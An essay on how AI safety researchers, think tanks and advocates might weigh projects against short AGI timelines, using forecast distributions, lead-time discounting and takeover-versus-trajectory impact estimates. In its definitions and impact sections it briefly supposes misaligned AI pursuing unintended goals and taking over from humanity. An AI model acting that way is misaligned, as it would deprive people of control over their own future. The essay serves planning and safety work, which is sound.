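# Research, advocacy and policy work under short AGI timelines

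## What short timelines are and why they matter for planning

People who work on the safety and governance of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree widely about when AI systems will change the world. Some expect this within a year or two, others around the middle of the century. The disagreement matters for planning because a doctorate, a book or a new law takes years to have any effect, and the effort may come to nothing if the technology arrives first. Other work may be worth more if little time is left.

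A *timeline* is a probability distribution over the year in which AI reaches a stated level. The level that matters most for planning is *transformative AI*, which means AI that changes the world as much as doubling the rate of technological progress would, or that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned (pursued goals its developers did not intend). Most plans need to produce results before transformative AI arrives, because the upheaval would probably overtake any later results. *Short timelines* means that transformative AI arrives within about five years of the time of speaking.

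The more familiar term, *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), means AI that is roughly as good as humans, or better, at most intellectual tasks, but authors differ widely on how capable a system must be to qualify. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, mostly avoids the term for that reason. In *“Long” timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025), she uses "human-level AI" instead and considers its vagueness an advantage.

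*Automated AI research and development* means AI doing the work that produces better AI, and it comes in degrees. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for progress that AI has "dramatically accelerated". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold as requiring that capabilities improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and that AI is plausibly the cause. This threshold falls short of full automation, and humans could still be running everything when it is reached. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calls its version of full automation a Superhuman AI Researcher. A company that had one would rather rely on AI with no human researchers than employ the world's best human researchers with no AI. Forecasters watch this milestone closely because an AI that does AI research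 well can help build its successor, so a fairly specialised system might quickly lead to a transformative one.

### Median, most likely year and 80% interval

A single year is a poor summary of a timeline. Suppose that at the start of 2027 a forecaster spreads her probability like this (the numbers are invented):

| Arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 18% | 28% |
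| 2029 | 12% | 40% |
| 2030 | 10% | 50% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% | 70% |
| 2036–2050 | 20% | 90% |
| After 2050, or never | 10% | 100% |

Her most likely year, the mode, is 2028, but she gives only a 28% chance of arrival by the end of that year. Her median is the end of 2030, meaning she thinks arrival by then is as likely as not. Her 80% interval runs from the end of 2027 to the end of 2050, with 10% of the probability on either side. Both "2028" and "probably before 2050" are accurate summaries of her forecast, but someone who hears only the first will make very different plans from someone who hears only the second.

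The mode comes before the median here because AI can't arrive before today but could arrive decades after the most likely year, which gives the distribution a long tail on one side. Real forecasts tend to have the same shape, and this causes confusion. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a detailed story of superhuman AI arriving in 2027. In November 2025 they added a note, to prevent misunderstandings, that 2027 had been their most likely year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later.

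### How forecasts stood in 2026

"Short" timelines used to be much longer. It was once bold to claim that human-level AI might arrive before 2050, and Toner cites a 2016 post that took 8,500 words to defend a more than 10% chance of it arriving by 2036. As Toner describes the old debate, one side thought advanced AI might be a couple of decades away and wanted to prepare, while the other thought preparing was a waste of time. By 2025, she found that both company leaders and traditional sceptics gave estimates of between three and twenty years. A guess of fifteen years once sounded alarmist but is now considered sceptical. On Metaculus, a website that pools predictions from volunteers, the average forecast for AGI fell from about 50 years away to about five in the space of five years.

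The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, revises its forecasts every few months. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) forecasts when AI will reach the Automated Coder milestone, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They did so in large part because METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had measured faster growth in the length of programming tasks that models can complete.

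By August the forecasts had become only slightly shorter, but Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had a new favourite forecasting method, simple enough to work through by hand. It defines *uplift* as the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median guesses were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder milestone. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the milestone in spring 2028. The answer is fairly sensitive to the starting point. A METR study had found an uplift of at most 1.2, though METR thought the figure was biased downwards, and starting from 1.2 gives a date about a year later. In the AI Futures Project's August post, Brendan Halstead gave a 60%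 chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, compared with 70% from the full model, partly to allow for unknown unknowns.

Forecasters made a big revision to their AGI timelines in November 2026. It followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on eleven weeks of work with the company's internal data and staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR tentatively attributed about four-fifths of the current acceleration to AI. Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone. In August, even under their most aggressive model, the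 probability of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%. All of these forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided that nobody substantially and deliberately slows development. They also give a 35–65% probability that Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028, meaning AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

That is a large update to base mainly on one report about one company, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 once models from other companies are included. Lifland and colleagues, who published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, got central dates from February 2027 to mid-2028,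 depending on the method. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thezvi thinks the update points in the right direction but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Another 2026 post, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, puts the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%, up from about 15%.

One panel of forecasters gave a much later median date for AGI, 2050. The panel was surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute and included experts and people with strong forecasting records. The institute defines AGI as AI that outperforms the top 10% of professionals on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. Lee (2026) reports these June results in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article on whether anyone can score the forecast "AGI 2027".

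Company leaders tend to give ranges. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in October that AGI was two to three years away. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) gives his definition of AGI as human-level cognition across the full range of human abilities. In December 2025, he was still saying five to ten years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). His colleague Shane Legg raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65% in November, according to Inc. Russia, which gave no definition of AGI.

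### Why the dates do not compare

Averaging these dates would be misleading, partly because they refer to different milestones. An Automated Coder replaces software engineers in an AI company, a Superhuman AI Researcher replaces the researchers as well, and Top-Expert-Dominating AI could replace white-collar workers everywhere, so even one person's forecasts for the three can be years apart. Some forecasts don't define their milestone. The investor Nathan Benaich ended the predictions in his *State of AI Report 2026* with "AGI 2027" and, as Lee complains, gave no definition by which to judge the prediction a year later.

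The forecasts also differ in their conditions, timing and form. Since August the AI Futures Project has forecast what happens if development goes as fast as technically feasible, so a government-imposed pause would not count against its dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered in April and May, months before the METR report. A median, a two-to-three-year range and a 65% probability by some date describe different parts of a distribution.

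The Institute's AGI requires, if anything, less skill than Top-Expert-Dominating AI, yet the Institute's median is still more than twenty years later than the AI Futures Project's current dates. The cost ceiling and the no-slowdown condition may explain part of that gap, but most of it looks like a real disagreement about the speed of progress.

Recent track records favour forecasters who expect faster progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters, the people with the best records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated progress most. AI experts had also underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, as what they expected within six months took six to eighteen. This is a good reason to give less weight to a median AGI forecast of 2050,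 but eighteen months of results can't establish how hard the final steps to AGI will be.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks overstate AI's abilities because they favour tidy tasks that can be marked automatically. He finds that on real research tasks inside OpenAI, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or extrapolations from METR's chart would imply. His objection also applies to the November update, since much of METR's evidence about Anthropic comes from tasks with clear answers too. Given all this evidence, one could reasonably assign a large share of probability to AGI arriving in the next five years and still leave a good deal for 2035 and beyond.

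For someone choosing a project, the real deadline is the "Point of No Return", after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and none of these medians is quite an estimate of that date. thezvi lists it among several other things that people mean by timelines, including the time until AI has an impact in the physical world. The deadline could fall well before the public notices anything unusual, if the decisions that matter happen inside a few companies, or years after a laboratory first automates its research. thezvi also warns against planning for only one date, arguing that a plan should hold up whether or not the world is disrupted by the end of 2027.

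### Three kinds of work and how they are supposed to help

Academic research works through other experts. A researcher studies a question, publishes the result after peer review, and hopes that others will build on it until a developer adopts the method or a regulator relies on the finding. Universities also train people, and over a long career that may matter more than the papers. When Allan Dafoe set out to found the field of AI governance around 2016, hardly anyone knew what the phrase meant. Hundreds of people now work in it, and governments compete to hire them. Researchers can also skip the journals. METR posted its Anthropic report on its own website, and within five days the report had changed prominent forecasts.

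Think-tank work has a narrower audience. Analysts turn a problem into something an official or a company can use, such as a briefing, a draft clause or a proposed standard. This work has an effect when somebody with authority uses it, often because a bill is already under consideration or an accident has made the problem urgent. The AI Futures Project does this work as well as forecasting. In 2026 it published a long-range plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, and proposals for regulation in the United States.

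Public advocacy works through voters, journalists and customers. If enough people care about an issue, politicians and executives find it hard to ignore, and they change a law or a company's conduct. Kokotajlo and colleagues aimed above all for accuracy in *AI 2027*, but they also hoped to start a broad conversation about where AI was heading and how to steer it. Research and policy work mostly take AGI's arrival date as given, but advocates sometimes try to change it. In November, for example, Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement.

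The date when transformative AI arrives may affect a project's value in three ways, though some people in the field think the right actions hardly depend on timelines. First, the project may finish too late because its *lead time*, the time from its start until its result can influence decisions, runs past that date. Second, even if the project finishes in time, its *leverage*, the amount of good the same effort does, may depend on when AI arrives. Leverage can rise when few others are prepared or fall when nobody has time to act on the result. Third, later AI systems may be able to do the work at a fraction of the cost, in which case doing it now gains only the use of the answer in the meantime.

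## How a project's lead time reduces its value

The simplest way to allow for a project's lead time is to multiply the good it would do if it finished in time by the chance that it does finish in time. Call the good *V* and the lead time *d*. The *on-time probability*, *S(d)*, is the chance that transformative AI has not arrived before *d* years are over. Then:

expected value = *V* × *S(d)*

Anyone with a timeline can calculate *S(d)* by subtracting the running total from 100%. If the hypothetical forecaster from earlier starts work in January 2027, a one-year project keeps 90% of its value, a four-year project keeps 50%, and a nine-year project keeps 30%.

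Now suppose she has to choose between a fast project and a slow one. The slow project is the better bet if its *V* × *S(long)* is larger than the fast project's *V* × *S(short)*. Rearranging gives a break-even rule:

value of slow project ÷ value of fast project > *S(short)* ÷ *S(long)*

Her four-year project therefore has to be 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8 times as good as her one-year project, and her nine-year project has to be three times as good. A delay reduces a project's value more when AI is more likely to arrive during that delay. She puts the chance of AI arriving in 2028 at 18%, so a slip from the end of 2027 to the end of 2028 lowers a project's chance of finishing in time by 18 percentage points. A slip from the end of 2034 to the end of 2035 lowers it by only about four.

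### Two estimates for a five-year project

*Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026) applies this calculation to writing a book. Toby Ord, an Oxford AI governance researcher who wrote *The Precipice*, estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real impact. That includes planning it, winning a contract, writing it, waiting for the publisher, and then another year or more for it to influence the world. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, so a new book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. To be equally worthwhile, it has to be 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as good as a project that has its impact immediately.

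Ord used to think there wasn't time for another book after *The Precipice*. He still thinks that might be true, but now believes he gave the argument too much weight, since a 1 in 5 chance that the book would come too late reduces its expected value by only a fifth.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, gave much shorter timelines in his reply to the essay, with maybe a 25% chance within two and a half years and 50% within five. On those numbers, the book keeps half its value, so it has to be twice as good as an immediate project to be worth as much.

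Ord and Greenblatt are forecasting different milestones, though. Ord forecasts transformative AI, which he chose to mark when people's work needs to have had its effect. Greenblatt forecasts full automation of AI research and development, which could come earlier. A project that finishes between the two is still on time by Ord's standard, so Greenblatt's 50% may overstate the loss.

If transformative AI arrived a year after AI fully automated AI research, a five-year project would be late only if that automation happened within four years. Spreading Greenblatt's probability evenly between his two dates gives a 40% chance of this, so the project keeps 60% of its value and the multiplier falls from 2 to about 1.7. If transformative AI followed within weeks instead, the multiplier would stay close to 2. Most of the disagreement with Ord remains in both cases.

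Almost no real project pays off immediately, so these multipliers slightly overstate how much better slow work has to be. Ord's 80% interval begins about three years from now, so he gives a three-year project a 90% chance of being on time. The book has to be only 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or about 1.13, times as good as that project. On Greenblatt's estimates, a five-year project has to be 0.75 ÷ 0.5 = 1.5 times as good as one that takes two and a half years.

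That comparison leaves out the second short project the researcher could do after finishing the first. If each is worth 1 when on time, the pair is worth 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25 on Greenblatt's numbers, so a single five-year project has to be worth 2.5 when on time to match them. Even with no deadline, it would have to be worth 2, because it takes twice as much of her time as one short project. Short timelines therefore raise the value it needs by a quarter, rather than by half as in the earlier comparison, because the second short project might also be too late.

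### Kokotajlo's forecast by presidential term

Ord also split Daniel Kokotajlo's distribution, as of March 2026, by US presidential term. The distribution covers when AI might become at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last two columns below show the formula applied to a project that delivers its benefits at the very end of each term.

| Presidential term | Chance of arrival during the term | Value the project keeps | How many times as good as an immediate project it must be |
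|---|---|---|---|
| Current, to January 2029 | 28% | 72% | 1.4 |
| Next, to January 2033 | 35% | 37% | 2.7 |
| The one after, to January 2037 | 13% | 24% | 4.2 |
| All later terms | 24% | | |

The next term is the most likely one for AI to arrive in, but Ord thinks it would clearly be a mistake to act as if it will arrive then. Someone who did so would have nothing ready if AI came during the current term, and would miss the opportunities in the 37% of cases where it comes after January 2033.

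Kokotajlo's numbers went out of date quickly. By November, Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, gave a 35–65% chance of roughly the same level of AI before 2028. On that forecast, a project that can't influence anything until the start of 2028 keeps between 35% and 65% of its value, so it has to be 1.5 to 2.9 times as good as an immediate one to be worth as much. A project of about a year therefore loses more of its value now than a project of nearly three years did in March.

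I am wary of treating those multipliers as settled. The November forecasts leave out the possibility of a deliberate slowdown, which would make slow projects more valuable. Readers who accept Naam's objection to benchmarks will also want numbers closer to Ord's.

### How often a slow project is still the best one

Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, accounting for AI timelines will leave it as their best option about half the time. He reasons that the best option is often several times as good as the second best, so it can still be better even after a large discount.

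Half would look too low if lateness were the only problem. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, so he gives a twelve-year project an even chance of finishing in time. A ten-year project therefore needs to be less than twice as good as an immediate one to match it, and an option that is several times better easily exceeds that. But Ord also takes into account that AI safety and governance are probably more neglected now than they will be later, which makes direct work today more valuable. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) separates this kind of leverage from the probability of each arrival date.

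Ord is more optimistic about slow projects in Wiblin's *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded in July. He argues that a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its expected value, but that this is easily outweighed if the project would otherwise have 10 or 100 times the impact. The arithmetic is right, but it's hard to know in advance which projects would have that much impact. Ord's best example is Giving What We Can, which he and Will MacAskill launched in 2009 to help people give much of their income to those in the poorest countries. More than 10,000 people have joined, and he thinks they have had thousands of times the impact he would have had alone.

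That took 17 years, however, and on Ord's own timeline a project that needed 17 years from today would more likely than not be too late. Giving What We Can is also an example chosen in hindsight because it succeeded, whereas someone founding an organisation now has to include failed attempts when estimating its expected value.

Ord suspects that regret puts people off slow projects more than it should. They imagine spending years on something that AI suddenly makes obsolete and feeling foolish, which could happen even if starting the project was the right decision. The warning from thezvi against plans that need time beyond 2027 seems reasonable for society's plan as a whole, because something should be in place if AI arrives early. But as a rule for individual projects, it would exclude almost every new book, even one worth ten times as much as anything its author could finish next year.

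### Early results, late results and changes of plan

The formula treats all of a project's value as arriving on one day, but many projects can deliver some of it sooner. Suppose the author of a five-year book publishes its main argument as an essay after two and a half years, and the essay achieves 40% of what the whole project would. On Greenblatt's numbers, the project now keeps 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 60% of its value, compared with 50% for the book alone. This gain is easy to get if the essay takes little extra work, but it shrinks if writing the essay delays the book. Early delivery isn't possible for a treaty that has no force until the last party signs.

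Results can also keep some of their value after transformative AI arrives. If they keep a fraction *k*, the formula becomes:

expected value = *V* × [*S(d)* + *k* × (1 − *S(d)*)]

With *k* at 30%, a five-year project keeps 65% of its value on Greenblatt's numbers and 86% on Ord's. A method for preventing AI takeover probably has a *k* close to zero, since it's no use once a takeover has happened. Plans for a world with little work left for humans could have a much higher *k*. In the interview, Ord suggests that even a superintelligent system might need from six months to 20 years, depending on the job, to gain the experience that senior roles require. If so, there might still be time to prepare for mass unemployment after the deadline for alignment has passed.

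In another respect, the formula overvalues slow projects, because it counts a result at full value even if it arrives the day before transformative AI does. Some work does good only while it is in use. Suppose that transformative AI is certain to arrive in exactly five years, and that a scheme for monitoring AI companies does the same amount of good in each year it runs. A version that takes one year to set up runs for four years, so it does four times as much good as a version that takes four years to set up and runs for one, even though both are ready before AI arrives.

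Lead times are also uncertain, and authors rarely finish early. If a book planned for five years takes seven, the right on-time probability is the one for seven years. It is better to average *S(d)* over the plausible finishing dates than to use the date in the proposal.

However, researchers can reconsider a slow project as new evidence arrives. On Greenblatt's numbers, a five-year project starts with a 50% chance of finishing before AI research is fully automated. If that hasn't happened halfway through, the chance rises to 0.5 ÷ 0.75, or 67%. If evidence arrives that full automation is close, the researcher can switch to something quicker. The formula leaves out the value of being able to switch, which is largest for projects that build skills or contacts with other uses, and smallest for those where an unfinished result is worthless.

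### When to start

The discussion so far has assumed that every project starts today, but people can also delay work. Under the same break-even rule, waiting makes sense if it increases the work's value by a larger factor than it reduces the probability of finishing on time. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord examined why the same hour of work might be worth more at one time than another.

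Ord's main reason for waiting is *nearsightedness*, his term for the difficulty of seeing what form a distant threat will take and what would help. Someone who spends a decade on making self-improving AI safer may discover that another risk mattered more, that policy was the better approach, or that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. If that was right, waiting was worthwhile unless it cut the chance of finishing in time by more than a factor of ten.

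Some kinds of work, however, are better done early. *Course setting* means working out whether a whole effort is heading in the right direction, which is more useful before people have spent years going the wrong way. *Self-improvement* covers education, better organisation and political influence, which pay off for longer if they come sooner. *Growth* means using labour now to get more labour later. Ord thought that an early hour of movement building could very well produce a hundred hours of work, although growing too fast might change a movement's values or make it collapse. He estimated that an hour spent on growth or course setting could be worth ten times as much as usual. Like the figure of a tenth, this was an informed guess without measurements to support it.

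Short timelines make growth much less attractive. To make up for the risk of lateness over five years, resources have to grow by a factor of 1.25 on Ord's current numbers, or about 4.6% a year. On Greenblatt's they have to double, which takes about 15% a year. Ord's 2014 example of money in a bank or the stock market, which buys twice as much labour after two or three decades, grows at around 2–4% a year, too slowly in either case. A movement might grow fast enough, since Ord thought that movements could manage double-digit percentage growth until they had reached the people who were easiest to recruit. But any useful work the recruits then do has its own lead time.

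Ord was writing when the risk looked a long way off. He cited a survey of 174 experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading AI researchers, which left 25 to 35 years. So he recommended a decade of mostly course setting, self-improvement and growth, which is now over, with more research on specific risks in the decades after that. His own median of 2038 is for a different milestone but close to the survey's 2040, and it is only twelve years away. Nearsightedness is also a weaker reason to wait now that researchers can study the systems they are worried about.

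Even in 2014, Ord allowed that some early research was worth doing to find out whether a risk was credible, or to give the subject academic respectability. A reader of the version cross-posted from the Global Priorities Project wanted to go further, arguing that a movement attracts researchers by doing interesting research, and that only talking about research attracts people who like to talk. The reader added that concrete work teaches things abstract planning would not, and that a movement that keeps saving its effort for later might disband before using it. I find this persuasive, and more so with a deadline that could be five years away, because there may be no later phase in which to use the plans.

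Ord was least sure about *serial depth*, the need to finish one stage before starting the next, as when building a skyscraper floor by floor. Extra people can't do much to speed up this kind of work, so it has to start early. He didn't know how early, but the examples he had seen from business suggested a couple of years at most. With short timelines, serial depth can also be a reason not to start. If a research programme needs six consecutive one-year stages and only the last produces anything usable, its lead time is six years and its whole value depends on *S(6)*.

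## Whether work counts for more if AI arrives early

The on-time formula gives a project the same value, *V*, whenever AI arrives, as long as the project finishes first. But a project's leverage, or how much good the same effort does, may be higher for some arrival dates than for others. In his reply to Ord, Ryan Greenblatt accepted many of Ord's points but still thought most people should focus on early arrival, because he considers it fairly likely and thinks work has more leverage in that case.

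### The case for focusing on early arrival

If transformative AI arrives soon, the people already working on its risks will have done a large share of all the work ever done on them. If it takes twenty years, governments, universities and philanthropists will have had time to join in, and each contribution will probably matter less.

An extra researcher does less good in a larger field, and how much less depends on how fast returns diminish. One answer to a question on the forum LessWrong, *How much to optimize for the short timelines scenario*, assumes that the benefit of alignment work grows with the logarithm of the resources invested, so that each doubling of the field adds the same benefit. One more unit of work is then worth 1/*x* when the total is *x*, and an extra researcher in a field ten times as large does a tenth as much good.

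Nobody knows how large the field will be, though. Suppose that if AI arrives late, there is a 50% chance that the field will have grown 10,000-fold by then and a 50% chance that it won't have grown at all. If the value of today's work is inversely proportional to the size of the field, the work loses almost all its value in the first case and none in the second. On these invented numbers, it therefore loses only about half its value on average. Calculating from the average field size, which is about 5,000 times today's, would make the work seem nearly worthless.

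The same answer covers the case where AGI arrives in 60 years and the field is still small. If only the last ten years of work matter, the world will be no better prepared than if AGI had come early, but nobody can do that work today. If earlier work matters too, 60 years of it will have built up, compared with perhaps 15 if AGI comes early. With logarithmic returns, each extra year is then worth a quarter as much, because four times as much work has been done. So if old work stays useful, neglect can be a reason to prioritise early dates even if the field never grows.

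Greenblatt also thinks that early arrival is riskier and that most kinds of work achieve more where the risk is higher. The second claim can only be true up to a point. In a logistic model, the benefit of a little extra effort is proportional to *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of disaster. Raising the risk from 10% to 30% more than doubles the benefit, but raising it from 50% to 90% cuts the benefit by almost two-thirds, because at 90% most efforts fail anyway.

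In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney gives optimists and pessimists opposite advice. Someone who thinks disaster is unlikely overall should expect most of the danger to come from AI arriving unusually early, and so should focus on that case. Someone who thinks disaster is very likely should expect AI to arrive late in most of the futures that turn out well, and may do better to focus on those.

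Another argument for early dates is that people can fit their plans to a world they know. In a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, tlevin argues that they probably know which countries and companies will build the AI, roughly which techniques those companies will use and which politicians will be in charge. If AI arrives after a long slump and through a different technique, what anyone should do now is much less clear. Greenblatt adds that people think more clearly about things that are close and concrete.

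But knowing who will be in charge is less useful if they won't listen. Delaney considers this a reason to plan for later dates if one thinks the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to heed advocates of AI safety regulation. Overall, Delaney finds the arguments for early dates a bit stronger and suggests focusing on the 30th percentile of one's timeline. For the hypothetical forecaster from earlier, that is early 2029, almost two years before her median.

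### Takeover impact and trajectory impact

These arguments leave out how good the future would be if the work succeeded. Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill include this in the January 2026 note from Forethought, a research organisation, and distinguish two kinds of impact. *Takeover impact* comes from making an AI takeover less likely, and equals the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of a future without a takeover. *Trajectory impact* comes from making a future without a takeover better, for example by preventing a coup carried out with AI, and equals the improvement multiplied by the chance that no takeover happens.

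A footnote in the newsletter version, Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, has the exact expression. With *P* for the chance of avoiding takeover and *K* for the value of the future if humans do avoid it, it amounts to:

gain = (*P*₁ − *P*₀) × *K*₀ + *P*₁ × (*K*₁ − *K*₀)

The subscript 0 means without the work and 1 means with it. *K* runs from 0, the value of a future in which AI takes over, to 1, the value of the best future humanity could achieve. The first term is takeover impact and the second is trajectory impact.

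Suppose *P* is 70% and *K* is 0.27. Cutting takeover risk by one percentage point then gains 0.01 × 0.27 = 0.0027, while raising *K* by 0.01 gains 0.70 × 0.01 = 0.007. Trajectory work isn't necessarily better, since raising *K* by 0.01 might be much harder. Because the size of each gain depends on *P* or *K*, anyone comparing arrival dates has to ask how *P* and *K* differ between them, as well as how much the work would achieve.

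Taylor and MacAskill compare three dates for the full automation of AI research:

- **End of 2027.** One of today's leading American companies very likely gets there first. AI then improves quickly, mostly through better software, in a world with no binding treaties on transformative AI and little use of AI in government. People working on AI safety have plenty of money but too little time to spend most of it well.
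- **End of 2035.** The United States probably still leads, but China may have overtaken it. AI at least as good as that of early 2026 has had a decade to spread through the economy, and progress after automation is probably slower than in the 2027 scenario.
- **End of 2045.** China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. Safety researchers have had twenty more years to understand the problem, but the field may be crowded or the important decisions may be happening in China.

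### Calculating the value of the future

In an appendix, Taylor and MacAskill estimate *K* for each date. They assume that nearly all the value lies in "near-best" futures, and that reaching one requires avoiding several failures over the next century. They each estimate the chance of avoiding each failure, given that humanity has avoided AI takeover and all the failures earlier in the list. They set a fifth factor, the chance of a near-best future once humanity has avoided takeover and all these failures, to 1 for every date.

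| Chance of | Taylor 2027 | Taylor 2035 | Taylor 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | MacAskill 2035 | MacAskill 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Giving power to people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection or aggregation | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
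| ***K* as printed** | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |
| ***K* recalculated** | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

Extreme concentration of power means that fewer than 20 people control almost all the world's resources. The other catastrophes are mainly wars and engineered pandemics. Values are good enough if people who hold them would reach the best values through careful reflection. Reflection fails if, for example, people lock in their values too early or persuasive AI corrupts them. Aggregation fails if groups with different values can't make deals that leave room for the best outcomes.

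Taylor's factors for 2045 multiply to 0.157 (0.75 × 0.95 × 0.55 × 0.40), so her printed total of 0.14 is too low. MacAskill's 2045 total is slightly too high. After correction, both authors still rank 2035 first and 2045 last, although MacAskill's figures for 2027 and 2045 are almost the same.

Taylor's estimates of the future's value are about four times MacAskill's, mostly because MacAskill is far more pessimistic about good values. Only the ratio of the 2035 value to the 2027 value matters for comparing the two dates. The printed figures give 0.27 ÷ 0.21 = 1.29 for Taylor and 0.068 ÷ 0.044 = 1.54 for MacAskill. Someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point if AI arrived in 2035 would therefore need to cut it by about 1.29 points (Taylor) or 1.54 points (MacAskill) in 2027 to do as much good. Their thresholds of 29% and 54% more risk reduction come from these ratios.

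Based on the published figures, work aimed at AI arriving in 2045 would need to achieve 58% to 93% more risk reduction than work aimed at 2035 to justify choosing it. Correcting the multiplication in those figures narrows the range to 62% to 75%.

Taylor and MacAskill name extreme concentration of power as the main reason the future would be worse if AI arrives early, but it ranks third in their table. Taylor estimates that moving from 2027 to 2035 improves that factor by only 5%, and MacAskill estimates 8%, while their factors for values and reflection improve by 10–22%. This is partly because both count milder concentration, with perhaps a hundred people in charge, under values. Even so, much of the threshold depends on guesses about which values will win out and how well people will reflect on them, and these guesses are the hardest to check.

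### Adding the probability of each date

The thresholds compare leverage only. To choose between projects, one also has to multiply by the chance of each date. Suppose the hypothetical forecaster is a researcher who could cut takeover risk by 1.5 points if AI arrived in 2027, by one point if it arrived in 2031–2035 and by half a point after that. Suppose also that her earlier probabilities apply to the full automation of AI research. With Taylor's values for the future, the comparison looks like this:

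| Arrival | Probability | Cut in takeover risk | Value of the future | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 1.5 points | 0.21 | 0.032 |
| 2028–2030 | 40% | 1.4 points | 0.225 | 0.126 |
| 2031–2035 | 20% | 1 point | 0.27 | 0.054 |
| 2036–2050 | 20% | 0.5 points | 0.157 | 0.016 |

The figures for 2028–2030 are rough interpolations, since Taylor gave none for those years. The researcher's leverage would be higher in 2027 than in 2031–2035 (1.5 × 0.21 = 0.315, against 0.27). But she thinks arrival in 2031–2035 is twice as likely, so a project that helps only then is worth 1.7 times as much as one that helps only in 2027. A project aimed at 2028–2030 is worth much more than either.

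If the other rows stayed the same, 2027 would overtake 2031–2035 once its probability passed 17%, or 21% with MacAskill's values. Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, which puts their probability well above that threshold. thezvi's probability, somewhat under 50%, is also well above it. Ord's is below it, since he gives a 10% chance of transformative AI within about three years. For this researcher, disagreement about the dates matters far more than whether the threshold is 29% or 54%.

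tlevin prefers to spread probability over the most important decisions about AI, because they may come before or well after any technical milestone. In a conversation with tlevin, Greenblatt endorsed putting roughly 15% of decision importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. tlevin then multiplies these shares by 3, 1, 1 and 1/3 to allow for leverage. After rescaling to 100%, they become 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%, so the period before 2029 goes from the least important to the most important.

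These multipliers can reverse a decision. tlevin's example is a two-year master's degree starting in January 2027 that would make someone 40% more effective until 2036. Without the multipliers, the degree wins narrowly, 63 (1.4 × 45) to 60 (15 + 45). With them, starting work immediately wins by about 87 to 60. The break-even multiplier for work before 2029 is only 1.2, so starting immediately could still win if the advantage of early work were much smaller than threefold. tlevin admits that the multipliers could be totally wrong. They come from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey.

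### Direct workers, funders and people improving the long-run future

Taylor and MacAskill think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well clear the thresholds, and advise them to focus on early arrival dates for AI. If AI arrives soon, skilled people will be scarcer than money, because new staff take time to train and new projects take time to grow. People in AI safety also have unusually close links with the leading companies today, which makes it more likely that someone will use their work. If a government took over AI development, or development moved to China, many of these links would be of little use.

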